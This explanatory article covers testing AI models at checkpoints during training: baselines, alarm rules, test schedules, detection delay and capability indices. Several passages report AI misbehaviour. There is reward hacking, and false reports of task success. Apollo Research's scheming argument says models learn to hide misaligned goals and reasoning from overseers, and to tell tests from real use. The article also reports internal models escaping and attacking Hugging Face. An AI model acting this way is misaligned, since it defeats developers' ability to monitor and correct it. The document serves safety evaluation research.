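# Repeated testing of AI models during training: baselines, schedules and the detection of sudden changes

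## Training phases, checkpoints and the case for repeated testing

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting it piece by piece, using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set these parameters through training. They run the model on data, measure how far its output falls short of some objective, adjust the parameters slightly, and repeat the process hundreds of thousands of times over weeks or months. Safety testing before release has mostly focused on the finished model. In repeated testing, developers save copies of the model during training and run the same tests on each copy, so that every test yields a series of scores.

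### One model's development

The Allen Institute for AI published nearly everything about its Olmo 3 family of models, which makes it easy to follow. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Olmo 3* that their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 chips.

*Pretraining* took most of that time. The parameters start out random, and the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across 5.5 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other documents. The model gets most of its general knowledge and command of language in this phase. A freshly pretrained model continues the text it is given, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

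*Midtraining* keeps the same training objective but changes the data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens per run, chosen to improve mathematics, code and question answering, and included some instructions and worked reasoning. It took about a day and a half. Another day of training on long documents increased the amount of text the model could handle at once.

In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model trains on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with answers worth imitating, and starts to behave like an assistant. The Olmo team followed this with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with *reinforcement learning*. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a checker scores the result, and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. The model has no demonstrations to imitate, so it can arrive at methods nobody intended. One of these is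 reward hacking, or earning reward by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. The phases after midtraining took about nine days in total.

The order of training phases varies. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model that went through reinforcement learning before supervised fine-tuning. The team trained five separate specialist models by reinforcement learning, combined their parameters into one model in a few minutes, and fine-tuned the result. No single training run produced the combined model, so its scores can differ sharply from those of the specialists with no gradual change in between.

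A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. Developers save checkpoints so that they can recover from crashes. The K2 Team saved one about every 250 steps (a step is one adjustment of the parameters), deleted older ones over time, and kept a milestone for evaluation usually every 5,000 steps. Over the large model's 450,000 pretraining steps, that makes about 1,800 saves and 90 milestones. Some saved checkpoints did not lead to the released model, because when the training error spiked, the team sometimes went back to an earlier checkpoint and trained again from there. It did so 40 times in pretraining, once discarding 4,217 steps.

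Some developers publish their checkpoints, which lets outsiders do this kind of work too. *Represented but misread* (2026) traced a change in how models read out what they represent internally. It used copies of three open base models, including Olmo 3, that were released after each stage of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### What the tests measure

A *test battery* is the fixed set of tests that a developer runs on each selected checkpoint. A *score curve* plots one test's scores against training steps, compute or time.

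The tests measure either a *capability*, which is something a model can do, or a *propensity*, which is what it "tends to do", in the words of *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026). For example, a model may have the capability to write a convincing lie, while how often it lies to its users is a propensity. Evaluation has concentrated on capabilities, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). That paper introduced tests for four propensities, including risk aversion and the habit of giving opinions beyond one's knowledge. Systems with similar capabilities differed in task performance in ways their propensities predicted.

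The scores also need different reading. In the standard statistical model of a capability test, the chance of success on a task is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability and b the task's difficulty. More ability always helps. For a propensity, the later battery marks each task with an interval, a lower and an upper bound, because too much risk aversion can spoil a task just as too little can. So a rising propensity curve is neither good nor bad until someone has said where the acceptable range lies.

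A model's skill and its tendency to cheat are hard to measure separately. A checkpoint that cannot write a working program cannot cheat on a programming test, so a rise in cheating may partly reflect a rise in skill. A low capability score can also understate what a model is able to do. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks carried out at a computer's command line, the K2 Team measured a pass rate of 37.8% after midtraining, 46.1% after reinforcement learning and merging, and 70.2% at release. At the same three points, the test software rejected the model's replies for bad formatting 1.49, 3.26 and 0.11 times per attempt. Some of the gain from 46.1% to 70.2% therefore probably came from learning the reply format. Learning the format is a matter of *elicitation*, the use of prompting, tools or extra training to bring out an ability the model already has.

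### An invented score curve

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose a developer runs a battery of tests every 500 steps during a reinforcement-learning phase of 6,000 steps. One propensity test gives the model 400 tasks that no model could complete as asked, and the score is the share of tasks where the model reports success anyway.

| Step | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 | 3,000 | 3,500 | 4,000 | 4,500 | 5,000 | 5,500 | 6,000 |
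|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score (%) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 | 21 | 20 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 5 |

The score rises slowly to 7%, jumps to 19%, stays near 20% for a while and falls back to 5%. Someone who tested only the model at step 6,000 would reasonably conclude that this phase had left the behaviour about where it started.

Whether 19% is alarming depends on the *baseline*, which is the score, trend or forecast the developer compares it with. It is 12 points higher than the previous checkpoint's score, but it would be an improvement on last year's model if that model scored 25%.

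The interval between tests matters just as much. If the developer had tested every 2,500 steps, it would have recorded 4%, 7% and 8%, and missed the whole episode.

Comparing scores also requires a *noise allowance*. With 400 tasks and a true rate of 6%, chance alone moves a score by about 1.2 percentage points (one standard error, √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400)). Chance could easily explain the early drift from 4% to 6%, but the step from 7% to 19% is about five standard errors of the difference, which is too large for chance to explain.

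An *alarm rule* determines which scores raise an alarm. A rule that fires when one score is more than 6 points above the average of the first six would fire at step 3,000. A more cautious rule that requires two such scores in a row would raise fewer false alarms but fire at step 3,500, adding 500 steps to the *detection delay*. After an alarm, developers choose a *response*: stop the run, go back to step 2,500, search the training data used between steps 2,500 and 3,000, or continue the run and test more closely.

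The rate may have fallen after step 4,000 because training removed the habit of giving false reports, or because the model learned to give them only in situations unlike this test. The curve would look the same in both cases.

The K2 Team's monitor involved all five choices but tracked a much simpler quantity, the loss, which is the model's prediction error on its training data. Every 30 minutes the monitor compared the last 35 minutes of losses with fixed values. If ten consecutive steps all had a loss above 0.97 and the highest was above 1.2, it restarted training from the last checkpoint before the trouble. Requiring ten steps kept a single bad step from triggering a restart. The monitor's weak point was its fixed baseline, because the normal loss could change during training. When the team changed the mix of pretraining data, the average loss rose from 0.88 to 1.10 with nothing wrong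 in the run, and the team notes that such thresholds need retuning whenever the normal range shifts.

### Why test before the end

Loss is easy to track during training, but it doesn't show whether a model has learned to break into computers. Hillebrandt (2023) addressed this problem in *When training AI, we should escalate the frequency of capability tests*, at a time when few developers seemed to test real capabilities during training. Better algorithms and data make a run of a given size more productive, by amounts that are harder to predict than computing power, so a new model might suddenly surpass the old one well before anyone expected it. Hillebrandt wanted developers to pause a new model at a small fraction of frontier scale, measure how capable it already was, test more often as training went on, and stop automatically at any discontinuity.

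Testing repeatedly during training can give a developer time to prepare for a dangerous capability. A developer who first learns of it on release day must either delay the release or accept the risk. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in the company's safety framework. This evidence was one of two developments behind the stronger safeguards the company announced there.

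The other argument for repeated testing is that a problem may no longer be detectable by the end of training. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) applies this argument to scheming, which the organisation defines as an AI covertly pursuing misaligned goals while deliberately hiding its intentions or capabilities from its developers. A schemer escapes detection in the final model only if it chooses well when to misbehave and its reasoning is opaque to the people examining it.

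Early in reinforcement learning, the argument goes, a model is likely to fail at hiding a goal its developers did not intend. Suppose it works out that it should behave well in training to keep that goal. This is hard to do at first, so the model will probably spell some of it out in its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. It will also misjudge when someone is watching, and get caught.

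Further training then makes the evidence harder to find. Penalising the model each time it is caught misbehaving favours a policy that is more careful about avoiding detection. Penalties on long answers favour reasoning that the model doesn't write down, and training for a harmless tone changes how it phrases the reasoning it still writes. Developers who find troubling reasoning also have a strong incentive to fine-tune the model on more acceptable examples until the troubling reasoning no longer appears.

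The post's author puts the probability at a bit over 50% that scheming would be both detectable at some point after pretraining and much harder to detect in the final checkpoint. The author is less sure of the part about written reasoning than of the part about behaviour, and grants that scheming could arise in a form that nobody could detect at any point, in which case early testing would not help. The estimate is one specialist's judgement, without experimental support, about something nobody has yet seen in a deployed model. But the recommendation does not require a probability that high, because Apollo Research holds that even a merely plausible scenario would justify repeated testing.

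In tests on OpenAI models, Apollo Research found more explicit reasoning about being evaluated late in a reinforcement-learning run than early in it, although the run included no safety training. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use is harder to test. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on its model Claude Mythos Preview, also mentions active obfuscation "in rare cases with previous versions of the model". Anthropic still rates the overall risk as very low. It thinks that misaligned patterns arising after pretraining would probably show some signs, so that training would penalise them or monitoring would catch them, though not always. Monitoring would alert the developer to the pattern, but Apollo Research worries that training could remove the signs without removing their cause.

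### The case against

Testing intermediate checkpoints is justified on safety grounds when a property is hard to check in the finished model and easier to check during training. Most of the harm a model can do happens after release, when millions of people use it, while an intermediate checkpoint usually exists for a few days on the developer's own machines. Many faults that appear in a checkpoint but not in the released model therefore don't matter. For example, the K2 model's bad formatting peaked after reinforcement learning, but this doesn't affect users of the finished model, whose formatting anyone can test.

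The assumption that a model can do damage only after release has also weakened. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems, and days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried it out. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes them as models that escaped internal testing. The case also complicates the argument for more testing, because each additional test of a capable checkpoint is another chance for it to escape unless the test environment is secure.

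The amount of work involved is a harder objection to answer. The K2 Team's 70.2% on Terminal-Bench rests on 712 attempts, and repeating that at 90 checkpoints would take about 64,000 attempts for one benchmark. Apollo Research replies that tests on intermediate checkpoints can run alongside training, whereas tests of the final model hold up the release. That is a good answer to concerns about delay but a poor one to concerns about staff time. The same post describes developers' alignment teams as already rushed and short of resources, and testing intermediate checkpoints would leave them less time for the model that ships.

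Repeated testing can make the final test less informative. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's shortform*, objects to a procedure in which a developer runs the same tests on many snapshots, steers training by the results, and releases a checkpoint once it passes enough of them. The procedure guarantees that the released model passes, so passing is much weaker evidence that the model is safe. The objection applies more to steering training by the scores than to collecting them. A developer could address it by reserving some tests for the end, but would then have to build two sets.

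Rules that can stop a training run may also discourage testing. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that developers will pull out fewer checkpoints to test if testing one blocks the training of the next. It therefore proposes letting training continue during the waiting period and barring only the internal use of the checkpoint for anything besides safety testing.

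## Choosing what each score is compared with

At step 3,500 of the invented run above, the model falsely reported success on 21% of the impossible tasks. The table compares that score with six possible baselines, using made-up values for the three that come from outside the run.

| Baseline | Value | Difference from 21% |
|---|---|---|
| Previous checkpoint (step 3,000) | 19% | +2 |
| Last checkpoint before the phase (step 0) | 4% | +17 |
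| The run's own trend (a straight line through steps 0 to 2,500) | 8% | +13 |
| Control run without the new training data | 20% | +1 |
| Predecessor model at the same point in the same phase | 25% | −4 |
| Forecast from smaller models | 9% | +12 |

The previous checkpoint is the best baseline for dating a sudden change. At step 3,000, the rate differed from the previous checkpoint's by 12 points, so the developer had to search only 500 steps of training for the cause. At step 3,500, the baseline was the high rate from step 3,000, and the difference shrank to 2 points.

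Comparing each score with that of the last checkpoint before the phase shows the phase's whole effect, but not when it arose. This baseline works badly when the phase fundamentally changes how the model responds to prompts. A newly pretrained model doesn't reliably answer questions, so its rate of harmful answers is a poor baseline for the fine-tuned assistant. Merging also causes difficulty because there may be no single previous checkpoint. The K2 Team's combined model was merged from five specialists, so a tester would have to pick one or average their scores.

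Comparing each score with a trend line through the run's earlier scores allows for steady growth. This suits capabilities, which should rise and where the aim is to detect an unusually fast rise. It suits propensities less well, because a fault that grows at a constant pace stays on the trend line and goes undetected.

A control run starts from the same checkpoint and differs only in the intervention, such as a new dataset or a new reward. Anything that affects both runs equally cancels out, so this is the best of the six for finding causes. In the table, the new data accounts for about one percentage point of the 21%. The developer can therefore rule out the data as the main cause, but both runs still produce a model that gives false reports on about a fifth of these tasks. A control run uses as much computing power as the stretch of training it copies, so long ones are probably impractical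 for the largest models.

Comparing a new model with its predecessor shows whether it has improved, but doesn't reveal faults that both models share. A result of 21% may be unacceptable even if the old model's was worse. The two scores also have to come from the same phase of training. If the developer has swapped the order of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning since the last model, there is no equivalent point to compare.

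### Forecasts from smaller models

A forecast gives the score to expect from a model of this size, trained in this way. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found that a simple power law links benchmark accuracy to the training budget, as long as the ratio of training tokens to parameters stays fixed. For accuracy Q and training compute C, such a law has the form

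−ln Q = A / C^α,

where A and α are constants that the developer fits to small models. If small models score 40% at one budget and 50% at ten times that budget, the law predicts 59% at a hundred times. A large model that scores 70% there is well above anything the small ones gave reason to expect.

A developer who tests during training also needs an expected value for each checkpoint. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) offers one for training loss. When hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each weight update) are chosen by a particular recipe, the loss curves of models of different sizes fall onto a single curve after a simple normalization. If a large run departs from that curve halfway through, the developer can tell that it is off forecast without waiting for it to end.

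Forecasts are easy to adjust once the result is known, so the team behind Marin, an open language-model project, published its forecast first. According to Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, the team predicted a loss of 2.252 for a model with 129 billion parameters, and the finished run achieved a lower loss.

Forecasting how well a model can work as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps, takes more guesswork than forecasting its loss. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) checked six forecasting methods against past data. Some predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date, and others first predicted an intermediate measure, such as a common factor in many benchmarks' scores.

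Scores from small models cannot be used to forecast an ability those models lack entirely, because if every score is zero, there is no curve to fit. If a fault grows smoothly with scale, the forecast will already include it, so the large model's score will match the forecast and will not trigger an alert.

### Rolling baselines and slow drift

The previous checkpoint is a *rolling baseline*, one that moves forward with the run. The checkpoint before the phase is a *fixed baseline*. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 2% of a set of requests when a phase begins, and the rate rises by 0.3 points at each of the next 20 checkpoints. The alarm rule fires at a rise of 2 points. (Real scores also move by chance, which this example leaves out.)

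The rate starts at 2% and rises by 0.3 points at each checkpoint. An alarm that compares each score with the previous checkpoint never fires, and the rate reaches 8% by the end of the phase. If the alarm uses the fixed 2% baseline instead, it fires at the seventh checkpoint, when the total rise reaches 2.1 points.

Averaging several past checkpoints helps only a little. If the rate rises by s points per checkpoint and the baseline is the mean of the previous k scores, the newest score exceeds the baseline by s(k + 1)/2. With five past scores, the difference is 0.9 points. The developer would have to average 13 past scores, about two-thirds of the phase, to get a difference of more than 2 points.

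A fixed baseline goes out of date, as happened with the K2 Team's loss monitor when the data mix changed. The developer must then reset the baseline or put up with constant alarms, and each reset removes all earlier drift from the comparison. If a developer resets at the start of each of four phases, and the rate rises by 1.9 points in each, the model ends up 7.6 points worse without triggering an alarm.

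One remedy is an absolute limit, such as 5% harmful answers, that stays the same when the baseline is reset. In the example with 20 checkpoints, the rate crosses that limit at the eleventh. Someone has to choose the limit, and they can't derive it from the score curve. But a developer can apply a rolling rule, a fixed rule and an absolute limit to the same scores without running more tests.

### Putting different tests on one scale

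A baseline meant to last for years has another weakness, which is that tests wear out. Once models solve nearly all of a benchmark, developers replace it, and the new model and the old baseline then have no test in common. *Item response theory*, a statistical method from educational testing, gets around this by placing models and tests on one scale. The formula in the previous section had an ability θ and a difficulty b. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination a, for how sharply the test separates stronger models from weaker ones:

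P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b)).

In an invented example with a = 1 throughout, an old model scores 50% on test A, and a middle model scores 88% on A and 27% on a harder test, B. The scale has no natural zero, so we can set A's difficulty to 0. The old model's ability is then also 0, and the middle model's is ln(0.88/0.12), or about 2. A model of ability 2 scores 27% on a test of difficulty 3, so B's difficulty is about 3. The developer then retires A, and a new model scores 73% on B, which puts its ability at about 4. The developer can therefore estimate that the old and new models are about 4 units apart, even though they never took the same test.

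This comparison depends entirely on the middle model. If an error had raised its score on A to 93%, its ability would have been estimated at 2.6, and the estimate for the new model would have risen by the same 0.6. A developer who replaces a test should therefore run both the old and new versions on several models before dropping the old one.

The research group Epoch AI uses item response theory in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. Raw scores may need adjusting before the statistical model is fitted. For one benchmark, Epoch AI subtracted the score expected from guessing, then divided the result by the difference between the highest attainable score and the guessing score. If guessing earns 25% and faulty questions cap the score at 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes 50%.

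Index values are estimates and can shift when the data or the fit changes. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro a score of 153.99 in one data table and 153.06 in another. The shift is small, but a developer should still recompute the baseline along with the new score instead of copying it from an old report. The error margins are larger than this shift. In the second table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.71, with an interval from about 159 to 165, so Claude Fable 5's score of 162.48 is not a meaningful lead.

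Such an index can include checkpoints as well as finished models. However, poor formatting lowers the fitted score just as low ability does, so a checkpoint like the K2 Team's merged model, whose replies the test software often rejected, would score below its actual ability.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 against the trend

Anthropic introduced its own version, the AECI, in the system card (the report that accompanies a model's release) for Claude Mythos Preview. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Only a few models and benchmarks link the public and internal data, so AECI scores are not comparable with public ECI scores.

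Anthropic wanted to know whether its progress had sped up. It took only the models that had set a new company record, fitted one straight line to the scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The summary page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists the results for three breakpoints:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope | Ratio |
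|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The earlier slope hardly depends on the breakpoint, which makes the baseline more trustworthy. The later slope more than doubles when the breakpoint is Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview is then the only new model beyond it. The 4.28 therefore mostly reflects that one model's score.

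Days later, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used a simpler baseline, a single line fitted to eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises about 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above it, which Anthropic judged to be within the error of the trend, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. At 13.6 points a year, those gaps equal roughly one month and five months of progress, respectively.

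A baseline of only eight models gives a wide prediction interval. If the models are evenly spaced, the 95% interval for the next one extends about 3.1 times the typical scatter around the line in each direction. An excess of 5.8 points therefore falls outside the interval only if the typical scatter of the earlier models is less than about 1.9 points. Anthropic describes the historical trend as steady enough for a real departure to be detectable, so the scatter may well be that small.

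The score of Mythos Preview also has error, partly because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it to provide much information. In the two-parameter model, the information a test provides is proportional to P(1 − P), so a benchmark on which a model scores 97% provides less than an eighth as much as one on which it scores 50%. Anthropic estimated the error by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. This probably understates the error, because for a plain average, such refits vary only half as much as fresh sets of benchmarks would. Anthropic itself names the choice of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty.

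Anthropic also repeated the fit for each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break from the trend when it first appears. This check is useful for any trend baseline because the newest point always has the least data around it.

A bend in the trend does not show what caused it. Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from AI, though it kept the details private. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* offers another explanation, that Mythos Preview was above the line because it was a larger model. If so, the baseline mixed progress over time with a change in model size, and a line through models of similar size would have been a fairer comparison for Opus 4.7.

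The slope calculation counts only models that set a new record, so it excluded Opus 4.7, which scored below Mythos Preview. After one exceptional model, a series of ordinary ones could follow without lowering the later slope, until one of them set a new record.

A single index can also hide a jump in one field by averaging it with results from others. Epoch AI built a version of its index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of the trend. That result is more relevant than the general index to a developer worried specifically about cyberattacks.

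### Pretraining loss as a common yardstick

An index like the AECI takes hundreds of benchmarks, and someone has to keep replacing them. Pretraining loss takes only some text that the model has not trained on. For N tokens of such text,

L = −(1/N) Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, so the two measures carry the same information. A developer can compute the loss at every pretraining checkpoint, on the same text, for years.

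On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers use perplexity as a shared measure to compare their models and inform common safety standards. They would agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone.

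Pachocki also published OpenAI's own curve, measured on internal code that the company keeps out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the published curve, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

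Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's curve in return, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. The one that matters most for repeated testing is that pretraining loss does not register what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan compared models by loss and by AECI, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

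| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | as above | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | as above | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss fell by 0.002 but the capability score rose by 22 points, which is more than a year and a half of progress on Anthropic's trend line of 13.6 points a year. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not o3.

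The capability scores come from Anthropic's own index, so the uncertainty about benchmark selection described above applies to them. Still, a 22-point gap is hard to attribute to benchmark selection, and other evidence agrees with it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and Epoch AI links that acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Loss is a good baseline for pretraining, but a developer needs a different one for later training.

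Kaplan's other two objections are more about limits than measurement. Developers could change their training or evaluation format so that the loss makes the model look worse than it is. And if they could not go further in pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted from the reply in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, 2026).

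*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of such gaming. A model that can never produce the letter Z gives probability zero to any token that contains one, so a single Z in the test text makes its loss infinite, even if the model is extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but they might not agree on whether a new training objective or an odd tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) counts as cheating. The paper still supports the proposal as one measure among several.

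Changing the tokenizer can change a model's average loss per token even when nobody is cheating. Suppose a passage has 250 tokens under an old tokenizer and a model's average loss is 0.90 per token, for a total of 225. A new tokenizer splits the same passage into 225 longer tokens. A model that predicts the passage exactly as well still has a total loss of 225, so its average is now 1.00. The difference of 0.10 is as large as four and a half years of OpenAI's progress at the earlier rate. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for a switch of this kind between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which doesn't depend on the tokenizer, would remove the effect.

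Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for testing every developer's models. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own code. According to oaoage, Kaplan's article treats only the slopes of the two loss curves as comparable.

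## How often to test

After choosing a baseline, a developer has to decide how far apart to space the tests and what unit to measure the spacing in. The unit determines which parts of a run get tested most.

### Units for the interval

*Training steps* are the easiest unit to count, but the same number of steps covers twice as much training if a developer doubles the data in each step. Counting *tokens* avoids that problem. Neither unit accounts for model size, so 100 billion tokens can mean very different amounts of training for a small model and a large one.

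*Training compute* takes account of both size and data. A common approximation for the number of operations in pretraining is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Olmo 3, with 32 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion tokens, comes to about 10^24 operations.

*Effective compute* also counts gains from better algorithms and data. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), a K-fold increase means a pretrained model has improved on the relevant tasks as much as if the company had trained the baseline model with K times the compute. If a developer doubles the compute and better data makes each operation as useful as two were before, effective compute rises fourfold. The developer has to infer this figure from test scores, so its accuracy depends on the tests and the scaling trend used to infer it. Anthropic called measuring effective compute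 an open research question.

Anthropic had no such measure for fine-tuning and better elicitation, so it used calendar time for those. Calendar time is unambiguous, but six months may bring several major improvements or none.

In reinforcement learning, developers can also space tests by *reward gained*, and in any phase they can test after *events*, such as a change of data mix. Testing after events catches some changes that schedules based on other units miss. For example, merging the K2 Team's specialist models took no training steps, so a schedule based only on steps would not include a test of the merged model.

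Developers usually set compute intervals as multiples because capabilities tend to follow the logarithm of compute. Adding 10^24 operations doubles the compute of a run that has used 10^24, but adds only 1% to one that has used 10^26. With tests at every k-fold rise, the number of intervals between C₀ and C₁ is

ln(C₁/C₀) / ln k.

From 10^24 to 10^26 operations, that gives about 3.3 intervals if the developer tests at each fourfold rise, and 6.6 at each doubling.

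Spacing tests by multiples of compute works less well within a single run. Suppose a run lasts 100 days at constant speed. If the developer tests at each fourfold increase in compute, with the last test at the end of the run, the tests fall on days 1.6, 6.3, 25 and 100, leaving 75 days between the last two. Testing at each doubling would still leave a gap of 50 days. To catch changes during a long run, the rule therefore also needs a limit on the number of days or training steps between tests.

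### Detection delay

Suppose a lasting change is equally likely to happen at any point between two tests. On average, the next test is half an interval away. If each test catches the change with probability q, independently of the others, the developer needs 1/q tests on average, and every test after the first adds a full interval. The mean detection delay, in intervals, is therefore

1/2 + (1/q − 1) = 1/q − 1/2.

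A perfect test detects a change after a mean delay of 0.5 intervals. The mean delay rises to 0.75 intervals at q = 0.8 and to 1.5 at q = 0.5. Some changes take much longer to detect. At q = 0.5, the first three tests all miss one change in eight, compared with one in 125 at q = 0.8.

Tests also take time to run. If training continues in the meantime, a test that takes time T at intervals of length I gives a mean delay of

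I × (1/q − 1/2) + T.

*Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, gives typical testing times. Comparisons with earlier models on mostly automated benchmarks take days. Tests of whether a model can overcome a specific obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skills, take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if early results need investigating.

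With a 10-day interval and q = 0.8, a three-day test has a mean delay of 10.5 days and a two-week test has one of 21.5 days. Testing every five days would only cut the two-week test's delay to about 18 days. Speeding up a slow test therefore helps more than running it more often.

The formula assumes that the change lasts. A temporary change can start and end between two tests, as in the invented run above. If the change lasts 1,500 steps and the developer tests every 2,500, a test falls within it 60% of the time. At q = 0.8, the chance of detecting it is 48%.

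### Trading the interval against test size

With a fixed budget, testing more often means using fewer tasks each time, which makes each score less precise. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, gives the 95% margin of error for a score near 50% as about 16 points either way with 36 samples and 4.4 points with 500. A 16-point margin is larger than almost every difference between neighbouring checkpoints.

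The same trade-off affects signals that take little compute to collect. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) describes detectors that checked small image-recognition networks every 250 updates. Longer windows of data gave smoother estimates but delayed the response.

Combining the delay formula with a budget shows which testing interval is best. In this example, a developer has a budget of 100 task attempts a day, and the true rate of a fault rises from 6% to 10% and stays there. For a fair comparison, each schedule has an alarm threshold that produces one false alarm every 200 days on average. The values of q come from the normal approximation.

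| Attempts per test | Interval (days) | Chance q of catching the rise | Mean delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.24 | 3.7 |
| 200 | 2 | 0.52 | 2.9 |
| 400 | 4 | 0.85 | 2.7 |
| 800 | 8 | 0.99 | 4.1 |
| 1,600 | 16 | 1.00 | 8.0 |

The best of these schedules is a test of 400 tasks every four days, though 200 tasks every two days is nearly as good. Daily tests are too small to detect the rise reliably, and the largest tests are so far apart that the developer spends most of the time waiting for the next one.

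The best schedule depends on the size of the change. If the rate rose to 19% instead, the daily test would catch it 96% of the time, with a mean delay of about half a day, compared with two days for the four-day schedule. A developer who worries about both sudden jumps and modest rises could therefore split the budget between a small daily test and a larger one every week or two. *What Broke & Why* recommends a similar split, with small tests as a "pulse" to see whether anything is happening and a fixed set of 500 samples per dataset for choosing between checkpoints.

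### Safety margins

A *safety margin* is the gap between the level at which a test raises an alarm and the level at which the model becomes dangerous. With a sixfold margin, a model that has just reached the alarm level would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. The developer needs at least one successful test before the model becomes dangerous.

If the developer tests at every fourfold rise, a sixfold margin always contains one test and, depending on where the tests fall, contains a second 29% of the time. If it tests at every doubling, the margin always contains two tests and contains a third 58% of the time. If each test succeeds with probability q = 0.8, the chance that every test inside the margin fails is about 15% with fourfold intervals and 2% with doublings.

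The developer could also reduce the risk to 2% without testing more often, by using either a test that catches 97% of cases or a margin of 36 instead of six. With the wider margin, however, the alarm would go off for many models that were far from dangerous.

Time spent testing also uses up part of the margin. In the worst case, a model crosses the alarm level just after one test, and its effective compute has grown fourfold by the next. A sixfold margin then leaves room for a further 1.5-fold increase. If training has run for 25 days by then and continues at the same speed during a two-week assessment, compute grows by a factor of 39/25, or 1.56. The model would therefore reach the dangerous level shortly before the results came in.

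### Tests that keep missing the same thing

All these calculations assume that a second test might catch what the first one missed. That is reasonable if the first miss was bad luck, such as an unusually low score on a small sample, but not if the battery has no task that would reveal the capability. In that case, running the same battery more often wouldn't help.

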